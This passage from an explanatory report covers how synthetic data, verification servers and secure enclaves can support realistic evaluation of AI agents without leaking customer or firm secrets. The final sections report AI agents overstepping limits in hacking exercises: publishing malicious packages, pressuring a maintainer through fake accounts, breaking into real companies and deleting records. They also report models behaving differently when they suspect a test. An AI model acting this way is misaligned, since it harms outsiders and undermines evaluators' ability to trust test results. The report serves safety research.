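| Invented office emails, very unusual wording | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Real Enron emails kept out of the training data | 12.3% | not tested |
| Random words | 2.4% | not tested |

The attacker could barely detect canaries with three copies each, but could detect many with ten. It could also complete some canaries from their beginnings. Access to the trained model again made detection much easier, so a custodian that releases synthetic emails should keep the model that generated them private.

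An evaluator might skip the training and have a language model rewrite each real email under new names. *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues, 2026) examines generators of this kind for location histories. Such a generator can reveal both what it learned in training and the records it is rewriting, because each output still corresponds to one real person. A rewritten version of the 9 May email might have a new name at the bottom and still describe the same machine, delivery date and leak.

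### A guarantee against every attack

An audit can show that data leak, but a good result doesn't prove that they are safe, because someone may invent a better attack. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does or already knows. A method $M$ for producing synthetic data satisfies it if, for every set of possible outputs $S$ and any two sources $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's records,

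$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's records can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ allows a small exception. With $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ and $\delta = 0$, the probability can change by at most a factor of 3. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a certain customer is in the source. The synthetic data can raise those odds to at most 3 to 99, a probability of 2.9%.

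To train a language model with this guarantee, the custodian limits how much any one text can affect each training step and adds random noise to the combined change before updating the model. Mitchell and colleagues tried this on a smaller Gemma model, with each canary appearing once in the source. Without noise, the model needed about 1,200 steps to predict unseen emails as well as a normally trained one, and with a very small amount of noise it needed about 2,700.

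So little noise gives a formal guarantee that is practically worthless, but the noise still helped. After about 1,350 steps, the model had lost some quality, but most types of canary were less detectable than the limit set by an $\varepsilon$ of $\ln 3$. When the model trained long enough to regain its quality, some of the invented office emails exceeded that limit again. The experiment measured leakage from the model itself, which is greater than leakage from the emails it writes.

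A formal guarantee of $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ would take far more noise, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't test how that would affect the emails. Experience with tables is discouraging. Raab and colleagues note that differentially private data have often been too inaccurate to use, and Templ and colleagues note that a small $\varepsilon$ can make the results useless while a large one gives little protection.

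### One person in many emails

The guarantee covers whatever the custodian treats as one unit. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment that unit is a single email, but a customer in a long dispute may have written ten. If $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3$ for each email, each one can triple the odds that a suspicion is true. Three emails can multiply the odds by $3^3 = 27$, which raises a 1% suspicion to 21%, and ten emails can raise it to 99.8%.

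The audit of the Enron model supports this, since ten copies of a canary were much easier to detect than three. Ten emails from one customer are less alike than ten copies of a canary, so their wording would probably leak less. But most would mention the same customer name, machine and fault.

To protect a customer, the firm would have to treat all emails from or about them as one unit and limit how many the model trains on. It can find the customer's own emails by their email address. Colleagues' emails about the customer are harder to find, because they may identify her only as "the lady with the leak". One email can also concern a customer, two colleagues and a supplier, and so belong to four people's units.

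Generating linked tables doesn't prevent attackers from identifying source records either. Yao and colleagues tested a generator that produces several linked tables, using records from a Czech bank. All ten of its files passed the distance check. But for more than half of them, an attacker with access to the generator identified more than 20% of the records that had been in the source, with no false alarms.

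### Secrets that belong to the firm

A synthetic environment can protect every person's privacy and still expose the firm's secrets. The €150 approval limit affects hundreds of complaints, so removing any one customer's emails wouldn't hide it. Templ and colleagues point out that differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from inferring a secret from patterns in a population, because those patterns don't depend on one person's data. On a complaints desk, these patterns include the rules for prices, refunds and fraud checks. A good synthesis is supposed to reproduce them, so a competitor can learn more about how the firm works from a more faithful synthetic desk.

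An unannounced merger appears in far fewer messages, but those messages usually belong to more than one person. Suppose five directors discuss it by email. Even if the method protects each director with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the synthetic data can multiply an observer's odds of a merger by up to $3^5 = 243$, enough to raise a 1% suspicion to 71%.

A security weakness, such as a server that still accepts its original password, may appear in a single technician's ticket. Differential privacy would limit how much that ticket could affect the output. DiSCO and RAPID would not flag a leak of the password, because they check only secrets that the custodian has listed as columns.

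Statistical agencies protect businesses as well as people, and Hu describes measures of how closely an outsider could guess the largest value in a business file. But each business in such a file is one record among many, while a complaints desk fitted to one firm is based on that firm's records alone. A differentially private method that protected the whole firm would have to produce almost the same desk without the firm's data, so there would be no point in using the data. Pooling the records of many firms would solve this problem, but evaluators rarely get the records of even one.

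A firm could adapt canaries to look for leaks of this kind. Before the synthesis, it would insert a few false secrets into its records, such as a merger with an invented company or a discount for an invented group of customers. Each would appear in about as many messages as a real secret of the same type. Someone who doesn't know the firm would then study the synthetic desk and try to pick the inserted secrets from a longer list. If they did better than chance, real secrets of that type would probably leak too. The test wouldn't cover types of secret the firm hadn't thought of.

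### Who sees the environment

The same synthetic desk can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. In *Privacy risk from synthetic data*, Raab (2024) writes that the risk depends on who receives the data and under what rules, whether the recipients think the data are real, what else they know, and what the custodian reveals about the synthesis method. She advises custodians not to publish details of their synthesis models.

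The outside evaluator is the easiest to control, because the firm can require a contract and a secure computer. But the evaluator usually knows which firm the synthetic desk imitates, so they can read every pattern in it as a fact about that firm. Withholding the firm's name from everyone else gives some protection, though a well-known detail, such as a leaking coffee machine, might still identify the firm.

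The developer of the tested model may see almost as much as the evaluator. Unless the evaluator can run the model on their own computers, everything the agent reads passes through the developer's servers. The firm needs to know how long the developer keeps the transcripts, who may read them, and whether the developer may train on them. A later model trained on these transcripts could repeat their contents to other customers or recognise the test.

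Anyone who obtains the synthetic desk by accident may also take it for the firm's real records. Someone once stole a laptop of Raab's that held synthetic data. She could reassure the custodians because she had encrypted the data and labelled them "Fake data". An evaluator can't put that label anywhere the agent might read it. They could put it on the encrypted container that holds the environment, but files copied out of the container would no longer carry it.

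If the evaluator publishes the test, the data also have to withstand future attacks. A simplified version of the 2025 word-pair attack, which Mitchell and colleagues ran on their synthetic emails, detected 1.5% of the invented canaries with very unusual wording, hardly more than guessing. Their own attack, published about 16 months after the word-pair attack, detected 32.7% of the same canaries in the same emails. A firm that had published such emails because the older audit found almost nothing could not have taken them back.

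## Trading realism against confidentiality

Before releasing anything, a custodian can compare the candidate versions on a *risk-utility map*, which plots disclosure risk against usefulness. An exact copy of the appliance firm's complaints desk would sit in one corner because, as Raab and colleagues point out, the original data have the highest utility and the highest disclosure risk. A purely invented firm would sit near the opposite corner because it reveals nothing about the real desk, so nobody can use it to learn how that desk works. Between the corners, the firm can discard any version if another is both safer and more useful. Among the versions that remain, more realism means less confidentiality.

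### Synthetic data measured in real records

A utility score of 0.83 or a risk score of 0.29 is hard to interpret by itself. In *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data*, Little, Elliot and Allmendinger (2022) convert such scores into a unit that census bureaus already know, the size of a sample of real records. Many bureaus publish a random sample of their census records, usually less than 10%. The researchers drew samples of 22 sizes, from 0.1% to 99%, from four census files and scored each for utility and risk. They then scored synthetic versions of the files in the same way and found the sample size that matched each version's utility and the one that matched its risk.

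The utility score averages how closely the counts in simple tables match the original and how much the confidence intervals of two regressions overlap with the original's. The risk score resembles DiSCO. An attacker who knows someone is in the original file looks them up by three to six keys, such as age and sex, and infers a secret, such as their religion. The score is 0 if this works no better than guessing from the overall shares, and 1 if it always works.

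The comparison covers three software packages. Synthpop generates columns one at a time using decision trees. DataSynthesizer models the relationships between columns as a network and can add noise for differential privacy. CTGAN trains a neural network to produce records that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Each cell below gives the sample with the same utility as the package's synthetic data, followed by the sample with the same risk.

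| Census | Synthpop | DataSynthesizer, no noise | CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1991 | 10–20% / 10–20% | 1–2% / 5–10% | 0.25–0.5% / 2–3% |
| Canada 2011 | 20–30% / 2–3% | 3–4% / 1–2% | 0.25–0.5% / under 0.1% |
| Fiji 2007 | 20–30% / 10–20% | 5–10% / 5–10% | 0.1–0.25% / 3–4% |
| Rwanda 2012 | 20–30% / 1–2% | 10–20% / 0.25–0.5% | 0.5–1% / 0.25–0.5% |

In Canada, Synthpop's file was as useful as a 20% to 30% sample but only as risky as a 2% to 3% sample. In the UK, Synthpop did no better than publishing a sample. CTGAN's file for Fiji was as useful as a tiny sample but as risky as a much larger one. A custodian therefore has to measure the trade-off on its own data rather than rely on a package's results elsewhere.

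With strong differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), DataSynthesizer's files were less useful than a 0.1% sample in every country and carried almost no risk. Even a very weak guarantee ($\varepsilon = 10$) reduced utility a lot. It also nearly halved the risk score in Canada and Rwanda, although Little and colleagues conclude that it hardly reduced the risk. Their conclusion fits the UK, where the score fell from 0.44 to 0.42.

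The comparison makes the samples look safer than they are, because the risk score counts only inferred secrets and not the chance that someone might recognise a real person in the samples. The "complete" files were also samples, so a whole census might give different results.

An evaluator can measure the value of a synthetic complaints desk in the same way. The desk with too many earlier payments produced a failure rate of 7.8% when the firm's true rate was 3.9%, an error of 3.9 percentage points. An estimate from $n$ randomly chosen real complaints has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.039 \times 0.961/n}$, which is also 3.9 points when $n = 25$. The synthetic desk therefore estimated this one rate about as accurately as 25 real complaints would.

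### A scale from empty forms to near-copies

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) grades synthetic data on six levels by how closely it resembles the original data. The last column of this table applies the scale to agent environments.

| Level | What the data keep | Disclosure risk | Comparable agent environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Structural | Column names and formats | None | A ticket system with the right fields and random entries |
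| 2. Valid | Also believable combinations of values in each record | Minimal | An invented firm, such as Eon's or SynthCorp's |
| 3. Plausible | Also the real distribution of each column | Not negligible | An event simulator set to a firm's measured rates |
| 4. Multivariate plausible | Also some relationships, loosely | High | A desk fitted to a firm's products, outcomes and refunds |
| 5. Multivariate detailed | Also relationships in small areas and households | Very high | A desk fitted to each customer's linked emails, orders and payments |
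| 6. Replica | Nearly everything except identifying details | Extremely high | A restored company archive, or real sessions replayed with a new model |

The ONS would call only the first two levels "synthetic" and the other four "synthetically-augmented", because non-specialists expect synthetic data to be harmless. If a custodian tries to preserve fine detail, whole real records are likely to reappear in the output, even when every value comes from a model. Turner et al. (2026), writing for Statistics Netherlands, describe a similar danger with the term "dummy data". A researcher who uses it for meaningless placeholders may assume that a colleague's "dummy data" are safe to publish without a check.

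Even level 2 can reveal confidential information. The ONS warns that a range of plausible values, such as the dates of birth in a long-running study, is sometimes too revealing. An invented ticket system that requires a team leader's approval above €150 discloses the appliance firm's real limit, even though every ticket is fictional.

The scale is also based on the assumption that risk rises with resemblance, which isn't always true of agent environments. An exact copy of open-source code discloses nothing new. EmailBench puts real names on invented messages, which exposes people without adding much realism. Evaluators do better to grade each part of an environment separately. They might combine real public code, the format of a firm's ticket system, and invented complaints.

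### Whether any believable firm will do

Census users need facts about a particular population, so a synthetic file about a believable but fictional country would be useless for planning American pensions. An agent evaluator might be satisfied with a believable but fictional firm, which has no secrets to protect. If so, evaluators need far less disclosure than census users do. This argument depends on three premises.

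One assumption is that the evaluator wants to learn about the agent rather than the firm. This holds when someone is comparing two agents, or asking whether an agent would ever invent a team leader's approval, since one clear case is enough to show that it would. It fails when the question is how often the agent makes mistakes at the appliance firm, a limitation shared by all invented environments.

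The argument also assumes that the agent can't tell it is in the wrong firm. A model that has never seen the appliance firm's files can't know that the approval limit should be €150 rather than €200, so an evaluator can change such details without losing realism. But the model knows how firms look in general, and it may notice that every receipt carries the time 06:00. To avoid such mistakes, an evaluator needs facts about many firms, such as how often customers complain twice about the same fault. An average over fifty firms reveals little about any one of them. The assumption is weaker for a famous company, for a firm whose archive a developer has bought for training, and for an agent that remembers earlier work at the same firm.

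The last premise, that results from one believable firm carry over to others, is the weakest. Suppose the appliance firm's staff sometimes compensate customers with a shop voucher and record it only as "GS" in the ticket notes. An agent that checks the refund table will miss the voucher and compensate the customer twice. If 3% of complaints involve such a voucher and the agent gets all of them wrong, its failure rate rises from 3.9% to 6.8%. Testing the agent at twenty invented firms would not reveal the problem, because no outsider would think to invent "GS".

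Synthetic data can understate rare features even when it is generated from the real data. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues, 2017) describes a synthetic version of the personnel records of 3.5 million US federal employees. In the synthetic file, American Indian and Alaska Native women earned 0.9% less than comparable white women, compared with 2.7% less in the confidential file. American Indian and Alaska Native employees are the smallest racial group in the federal workforce, which made accurate synthesis difficult.

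An evaluator can partly answer the objection by giving each invented firm its own unwritten convention and testing whether the agent discovers it. This measures a skill the agent will need at any firm. But only the appliance firm's own records can show how many of its customers would be paid twice.

### How agencies give outsiders the real result

Statistical agencies face the same difficulty when their synthetic files reproduce an analysis badly. The Office for National Statistics advises that using the real data may be unavoidable when a project requires high quality. Many agencies therefore offer *tiered access*, in which users who need more accuracy accept more restrictions. Barrientos and colleagues recommend a synthetic file for wide use, a server that checks results, and secure access to the confidential data for approved researchers.

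In this arrangement, researchers often use the synthetic file for practice. The ONS built a level 3 version of its Labour Force Survey so that researchers could test their code before travelling to its secure laboratory. Users of the Scottish Longitudinal Study also write code on synthetic extracts, then either run it on the real data at a secure site or ask staff to run it for them.

The US Census Bureau offers a *validation* service for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, whose regression results differ from the confidential ones by a median of 24%. Under the procedure that the U.S. Census Bureau introduced in 2024, a project goes through these steps:

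1. The researcher applies with a short description and a list of variables. The bureau checks only whether the file contains what the project needs, and expects to answer within five working days.
2. The bureau sends a link to the four synthetic files. It handles these requests twice a month, and the link expires after 48 hours.
3. The researcher writes the analysis and runs it on the synthetic files until it finishes without errors.
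4. The researcher fills in a memo describing the results requested. If the staff accept the request, the researcher uploads the programs, which the bureau also processes twice a month.
5. Staff run the programs on the confidential file and return any that break.
6. Staff check the results for confidential information and email the ones they approve.

The service is free, but the bureau limits how much output it will validate per project. A simple request with clean code can take as little as seven working days. The bureau doesn't promise a maximum turnaround time, and a program that breaks may have to wait for another round.

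The results must also meet strict rules. For an earlier version of the service, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Guidelines for Requesting Results of Analysis on the Confidential Data* told users to base every statistic on at least ten people, round most estimates to three significant digits, and leave out all minimums and maximums, since an extreme value may belong to one identifiable person. Users were also supposed to keep output logs under 20 pages, ideally. In a memo on rounding, the U.S. Census Bureau (2018) warned that changing the number format in a spreadsheet is not enough, because the file often still stores the exact value.

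The service takes a lot of staff time. Stanley and Totty, who helped to run it, write that staff checked the code, ran it and reviewed the output by hand, and that programs often broke because of missing components or different software versions. They think much of this could be automated. They also see a benefit in the delay, because researchers who have to settle their analysis before they see the real result have fewer chances to adjust it until something looks significant.

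### Returning only a measure of agreement

A *verification server* gives away less than validation does. Karr, Oganyan and Reiter described the idea in *Verification Servers* (2011). The user analyses the public data and sends the server a description of the analysis. The server repeats it on both the public and the confidential data, and returns only a score for how well the two results agree. One such score compares their 95% confidence intervals:

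$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w}{w_O} + \frac{w}{w_M}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the width of the overlap, $w_O$ the width of the confidential interval and $w_M$ the width of the public one. Suppose the interval for the average refund is €190 to €210 at the synthetic desk and €195 to €205 in the real records. The overlap is €10 wide, so $F = \frac{1}{2}(10/10 + 10/20) = 0.75$. The user learns that the agreement is fairly good but doesn't see the real interval.

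Barrientos and colleagues built a differentially private verification measure and tested it on the federal pay records. To check whether a group earns at least 1% less than comparable white employees, their program divides the workforce into 50 parts, repeats the analysis in each, and counts the parts that show such a gap. It then adds random noise to the count and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the share of parts with the gap. Each employee belongs to only one part and so can change the count by at most one, which moderate noise is enough to hide.

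A similar measure for trends revealed a serious error. In the synthetic data, Black women appeared to be catching up with white women after 2000. The program returned 0.14 for this trend, a clear warning not to trust it. In the confidential data, Black women went from earning 0.3% more than comparable white women in 1988 to earning about 1.4% less in 2011.

The warning did not include the correct result, which is the main disadvantage of verification. A user who learns that a synthetic result is wrong still needs validation or direct access to find the right one. But verification can be automatic and immediate. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts from WildChat with live traffic served a similar purpose, since it showed outsiders how far off the public chats were without revealing any private ones.

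Either service also lets the custodian choose a safer point on the risk-utility map. Barrientos and colleagues argue that if users can find the errors in a synthetic file, the custodian can release a less accurate file that protects people better.

### A validation run for the complaints agent

The appliance firm could offer an evaluator much the same service:

1. The firm describes its tools and the fields in its ticket system. From this, the evaluator builds a synthetic desk.
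2. The evaluator develops the test on the synthetic desk, including the agent's instructions, the rules for scoring and the program that runs everything, until it works without errors.
3. The evaluator freezes the test. Both sides record the exact files, the version of the model, the number of complaints and the rates that the firm will release.
4. The firm copies its mailbox, tickets and orders to an isolated server, where refunds and outgoing emails have no effect outside. It restores the records for 500 randomly chosen past complaints to the day each one arrived, and runs the agent on them.
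5. Staff score the results against the full records.
6. Someone at the firm checks the output for secrets and releases only the agreed rates.

The evaluator might learn that the agent failed on 4% of the 500 complaints, compared with 7.8% on the synthetic desk. The real copy would include the "GS" vouchers, but the evaluator would never find out what they were.

Scoring would probably take the most work. A simulated desk has a hidden log of the correct answers, but at a real firm somebody has to work them out. At 15 minutes per complaint, 500 complaints take 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work. The firm would also have to simulate the customers and colleagues who answer the agent's questions, so even this test wouldn't be fully real. The model's developer might also see the customers' records, which matters less if the firm already uses the same model at its real desk.

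The bureau's minimum of ten people would hide the counts of rare failures in a safety test. If the agent sent a customer's medical details to the wrong person in 3 of 500 complaints, the rule would suppress the figure, even though this is the kind of failure the evaluator is looking for. The firm could instead report that the failure happened at least once, which would reveal almost nothing about any particular customer to an outsider.

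### Trusting the custodian

Users of the SIPP file have little reason to fear that the Census Bureau wants a particular result, but a firm that sells its service with an AI agent might want a low failure rate. If the firm drew five separate samples of 500 complaints and reported only the lowest rate, a true rate of 3.9% would appear as about 2.9% on average. To prevent this, the evaluator can fix the random selection of ticket numbers in advance and require the result of every run. An auditor bound to secrecy could also rescore 50 of the complaints.

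The firm also has reason to distrust the evaluator. A dishonest evaluator could add an instruction to the test that makes the agent fail whenever the firm's approval limit is above €640. The released failure rate would then reveal whether the limit is above that amount. Seven such yes-or-no answers are enough to find a limit below €1,280 to the nearest €10. The firm therefore has to read the test before running it.

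Even honest questions can leak information if someone asks enough of them. Suppose the firm reports that the agent found an earlier payment in 20 of 500 complaints, and then in 19 of 499 when the evaluator leaves out one customer. That customer must have received a payment. Rounding to whole percentages would hide the difference, since both answers would be 4%, but a patient attacker could look for groups in which leaving out one customer changes the rounded percentage.

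Coarse answers give only limited protection. Karr and colleagues consider a survey file that hides incomes above a certain limit. An attacker picks 30 people with visible incomes, adds one whose income is hidden, and asks the server to verify an analysis of these 31. Only the hidden income differs between the released and original data for this group, so the attacker can try out incomes until the calculated score matches the answer. An answer of "between 0.8 and 0.9" would show that the hidden income was between $152,082 and $217,318.

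This attack fails if the agency has synthesised the whole column. Even so, Lin and Reiter (2024), in *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates*, warn that verification measures leak information about the confidential records. Karr and colleagues suggest accepting questions only about well-defined groups and adding noise to the answers. A repeated question must get the same noise each time, or the attacker could average it away.

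With differential privacy, the custodian can add up the possible leakage and stop answering questions when it reaches a limit. Barrientos and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 1$ for each question, so each answer can multiply the odds that a suspicion about an employee is true by at most 2.7. A firm that wanted to keep the total factor below 10 could answer only two such questions. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021) proposes that such accounting could replace manual review on a validation server. On a complaints desk, differential privacy would protect the customers but not the firm's own secrets.

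### Evaluators on site and sealed computers

An evaluator can go to where the data are instead of sending in a finished test. On site, they can follow up a strange result immediately and might ask a colleague what "GS" means. The firm has to trust the evaluator with everything they see, and it decides what they may publish.

AI developers have begun to allow this. In early 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. One METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as the publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

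In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. This is a useful safeguard for readers, who can't see what a company removed. An evaluator at the appliance firm could insist on the right to make such a statement or decline to make it.

Secure computing is meant to reduce the need for trust. A *secure enclave* is a part of a computer whose hardware encrypts the data in memory, so that even the computer's operator can't read it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises earlier proposals for private audits because they protect the model's owner but let that owner see the evaluator's test, and the owner could then train the next model to pass it.

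In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested an arrangement meant to protect both sides' confidential material, but used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. OpenMined, which supplied the software, concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the test fell short of the goal because neither side had anything confidential at stake.

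*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a trial that year in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate inside an enclave on Google's cloud. The setup kept the model's weights hidden from the evaluators and the questions hidden from Google. Because Google owned both the model and the cloud, the evaluators' protection depended on the hardware and on cryptographic checks. Google DeepMind (2026) says these checks confirm that both sides' material stays private.

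The trial protected a model and a list of questions. A test at the complaints desk would also need to protect the firm's records, and the enclave would need a working mailbox, ticket system and refund tool. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect data owners as well as AI developers. It notes that access to real or sensitive data is a problem for tests meant to predict real use.

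An enclave would keep the developer from reading the customers' emails and the firm from reading the test. But the firm then couldn't check the test for hidden instructions like the one about the approval limit, so it would need a strict cap on how many answers leave the enclave. Someone would also have to confirm that the firm had loaded its complete records and not a tidied copy, which encryption can't do.

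## Whether a safe test can look fully real

In the validation run at the appliance firm, the agent works on real complaints, but its refunds and emails never reach customers. The evaluator can't remove this last difference without letting an untested agent spend the firm's money and write to its customers. In 2026, AI safety researchers argued that this difference limits how realistic any safe test can be, however good its records are.

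### The argument from safety

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safe test restricts the harm an agent can do, because nobody knows yet how the agent will behave.
2. A useful agent has some real effect at work, so it could also do some real harm.
3. A sufficiently capable model could, in principle, notice which of these situations it is in.
4. A model that would misbehave when it could do real harm might therefore behave well in every safe test.

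The difference between the test and a real workplace comes from the restrictions that make the test safe, not from a careless cue in the surroundings or a suspicious task, either of which an evaluator might rewrite.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried loosening those restrictions to find out what models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested their hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had acted against real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

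AISI (2026) found no real-world harm, but it now insists that test environments prevent harm however the model behaves. Its tests no longer include open internet access by default. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says a lack of monitoring was common to that summer's incidents at several organisations. Monitoring would let evaluators make tests somewhat more realistic. But a monitor that blocks every harmful action is itself a restriction that the real workplace may not have.

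A good realism score doesn't refute the argument, because the realism win rate is an average and could reach 50% even if some real situations were unlike anything in the tests.

### Why nobody can measure the gap in advance

To measure how well a new model distinguishes tests from real use, an evaluator would have to observe it in both, which means deploying it before tests have shown that it is safe. The evaluator could build a "fake deployment" for comparison, but this would also have to be safe, so it would be another test. If the model behaved the same way in both, it might have recognised both as tests.

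Probes and counts of verbalised awareness may indicate something about the model's beliefs, but checking whether they do also requires examples of the model in real use.

Evaluators therefore rely on models that have already been released. Souly and colleagues used records of their institute's work with a released coding agent. OpenAI found nearly equal detection rates in live and replayed conversations, but the live ones had to come from a released model. Released models are often weaker than the one awaiting release, and they probably weren't trying hard to work out whether they were in a test.

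Researchers have suggested two ways around this. An evaluator could build a fake test and a fake deployment that are easier to tell apart than the real pair, then show that the model fails to distinguish even these. But this requires knowing how hard the real pair is to tell apart, and a single overlooked sign could make it easy. The evaluator could also run a series of tests, from obvious to subtle, and see where the model stops noticing that it is being tested. This works only if the model honestly reports what it notices.

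### How far the premises hold

The second premise is a matter of degree. If the appliance firm lets its agent only draft refunds, and a colleague checks and sends each one, the agent has little more power at work than in the test. The gap in power is wider if the agent can pay refunds of up to €150 by itself, and wider still if there is no limit. The firm can narrow the gap by restricting what the agent may do at work, but this makes the agent less useful.

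The third premise concerns what a model could notice, but current models often ignore plain evidence. *SayDo* (2026) is a set of safety tests for models that control robots. Its simulated camera pictures don't look like photographs, yet the models rarely mentioned this. In dangerous tasks where the reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect an evaluation in 19% of single-turn runs and 6% of runs where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

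The conclusion also depends on the model acting on what it notices. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of runs where it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of other runs. But in one run, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated evaluation, decided that the evaluators probably wanted the task done, and did it.

Recognising that an environment is simulated is also different from recognising that it tests one's conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises that might lead them to attack an uninvolved outsider. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt.

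Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. In 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be testing its conduct, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. This is the problem to expect if the argument is right, although it doesn't show that the newer models would attack anyone in real use.

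The argument is much weaker for ordinary failures. An agent that overlooks the customer's email of 9 May will probably overlook it whether or not the refund reaches a bank account. A more realistic mailbox still improves the estimate of such errors, and a developer can check the estimate by counting the same errors after release, as OpenAI does. The argument weakens the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour at work, mainly for models that look for differences between the two and act on them.

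Besides realism, *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two responses to such models: limiting what they learn about evaluations during training, and suppressing their awareness of being evaluated. Neither method measures how well a model could distinguish a test from real use if it tried.

### An upper bound from human experts

One proposal is to have human experts, instead of the untested model, try to tell test environments from real ones. The experts explore a set of environments without knowing which are restricted like a test and which give real access to things like the open internet and a shared computing cluster. The organisers can allow this access because they trust the experts not to do damage. The experts might judge each environment by checking whether its tools return realistic information.

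The experts use AI to help interpret what they find. The organisers label the transcripts of the experts' explorations with the right answers, train a language-model classifier on them, and test it on transcripts it hasn't seen. If neither the experts nor the classifier can tell the two kinds of environment apart, a model of similar ability probably can't either.

One assumption behind this reasoning is that the team is at least as good at the task as the model. People are probably competitive at exploring an environment, but language models can infer a surprising amount about a writer from a few lines of text. The classifier is meant to make up for that. It learns from known answers, so it doesn't rely on a model to disclose what it has detected. But it runs only after the people have finished exploring, so the team may still fall short of a model that can use such inferences while it explores.

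The other assumption is that the experts' environments are similar enough to the model's real tests and real uses. Some differences only make the bound more cautious. For example, people notice how long a reply takes and know about events after the model's training ended, so they may detect tests that the model would miss. A difference that helped only the model would undermine the bound.

Expert classification takes a lot of time. If experts spend four hours on each of 200 environments, half of them with real reach, they need 800 hours, or 20 weeks of one specialist's time. If they classify 104 correctly (52%), the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 59%, so they might still be somewhat better than chance. An evaluator can start with less expert time by training a classifier on the instructions alone or by having a released model explore the environments. These steps can expose a poor test,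 but a stronger model may still easily recognise a test that passes them.

Even if none of the 100 environments with real reach contained anything that revealed that reach, the true share of situations that reveal it could still be as high as 3%. An agent that handles a million real tasks could then meet up to 30,000 such situations.

The bound also doesn't apply to models far more capable than human experts, and it covers only one difference between tests and real use. A model could still misbehave at work without recognising that the work is real, perhaps because the situation is new to it. The proposal is meant only to help find models of limited ability that developers could trust to monitor stronger ones.

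### Mistaking reality for a test

An agent can also mistake a real workplace for a test. AI judges make the same mistake when reading transcripts of real sessions, where it harms nobody. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had access to real systems.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents spanned seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

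| Model | What it did | What it took its target for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Part of a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised the company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records | A real company that had agreed to take part |
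| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |

Only the first two models described their surroundings as simulated. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but was wrong about having permission, so more evidence that the company was real would not have prevented this incident. Anthropic replayed the model's run from key moments with small changes. Adding a record showing that the business was long established hardly affected how often the model engaged with the company's system (67% of replays, compared with 69% before). A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero.

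The evidence on Mythos 5 is more troubling. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, by itself, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as signs of a real system in about 1% of its steps. It described them as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and did not address whether they were real in the rest.

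In July, Anthropic explained the incidents by saying that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models said they believed, and that their reasoning favoured conclusions that let them continue. In replays from just before Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. A line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

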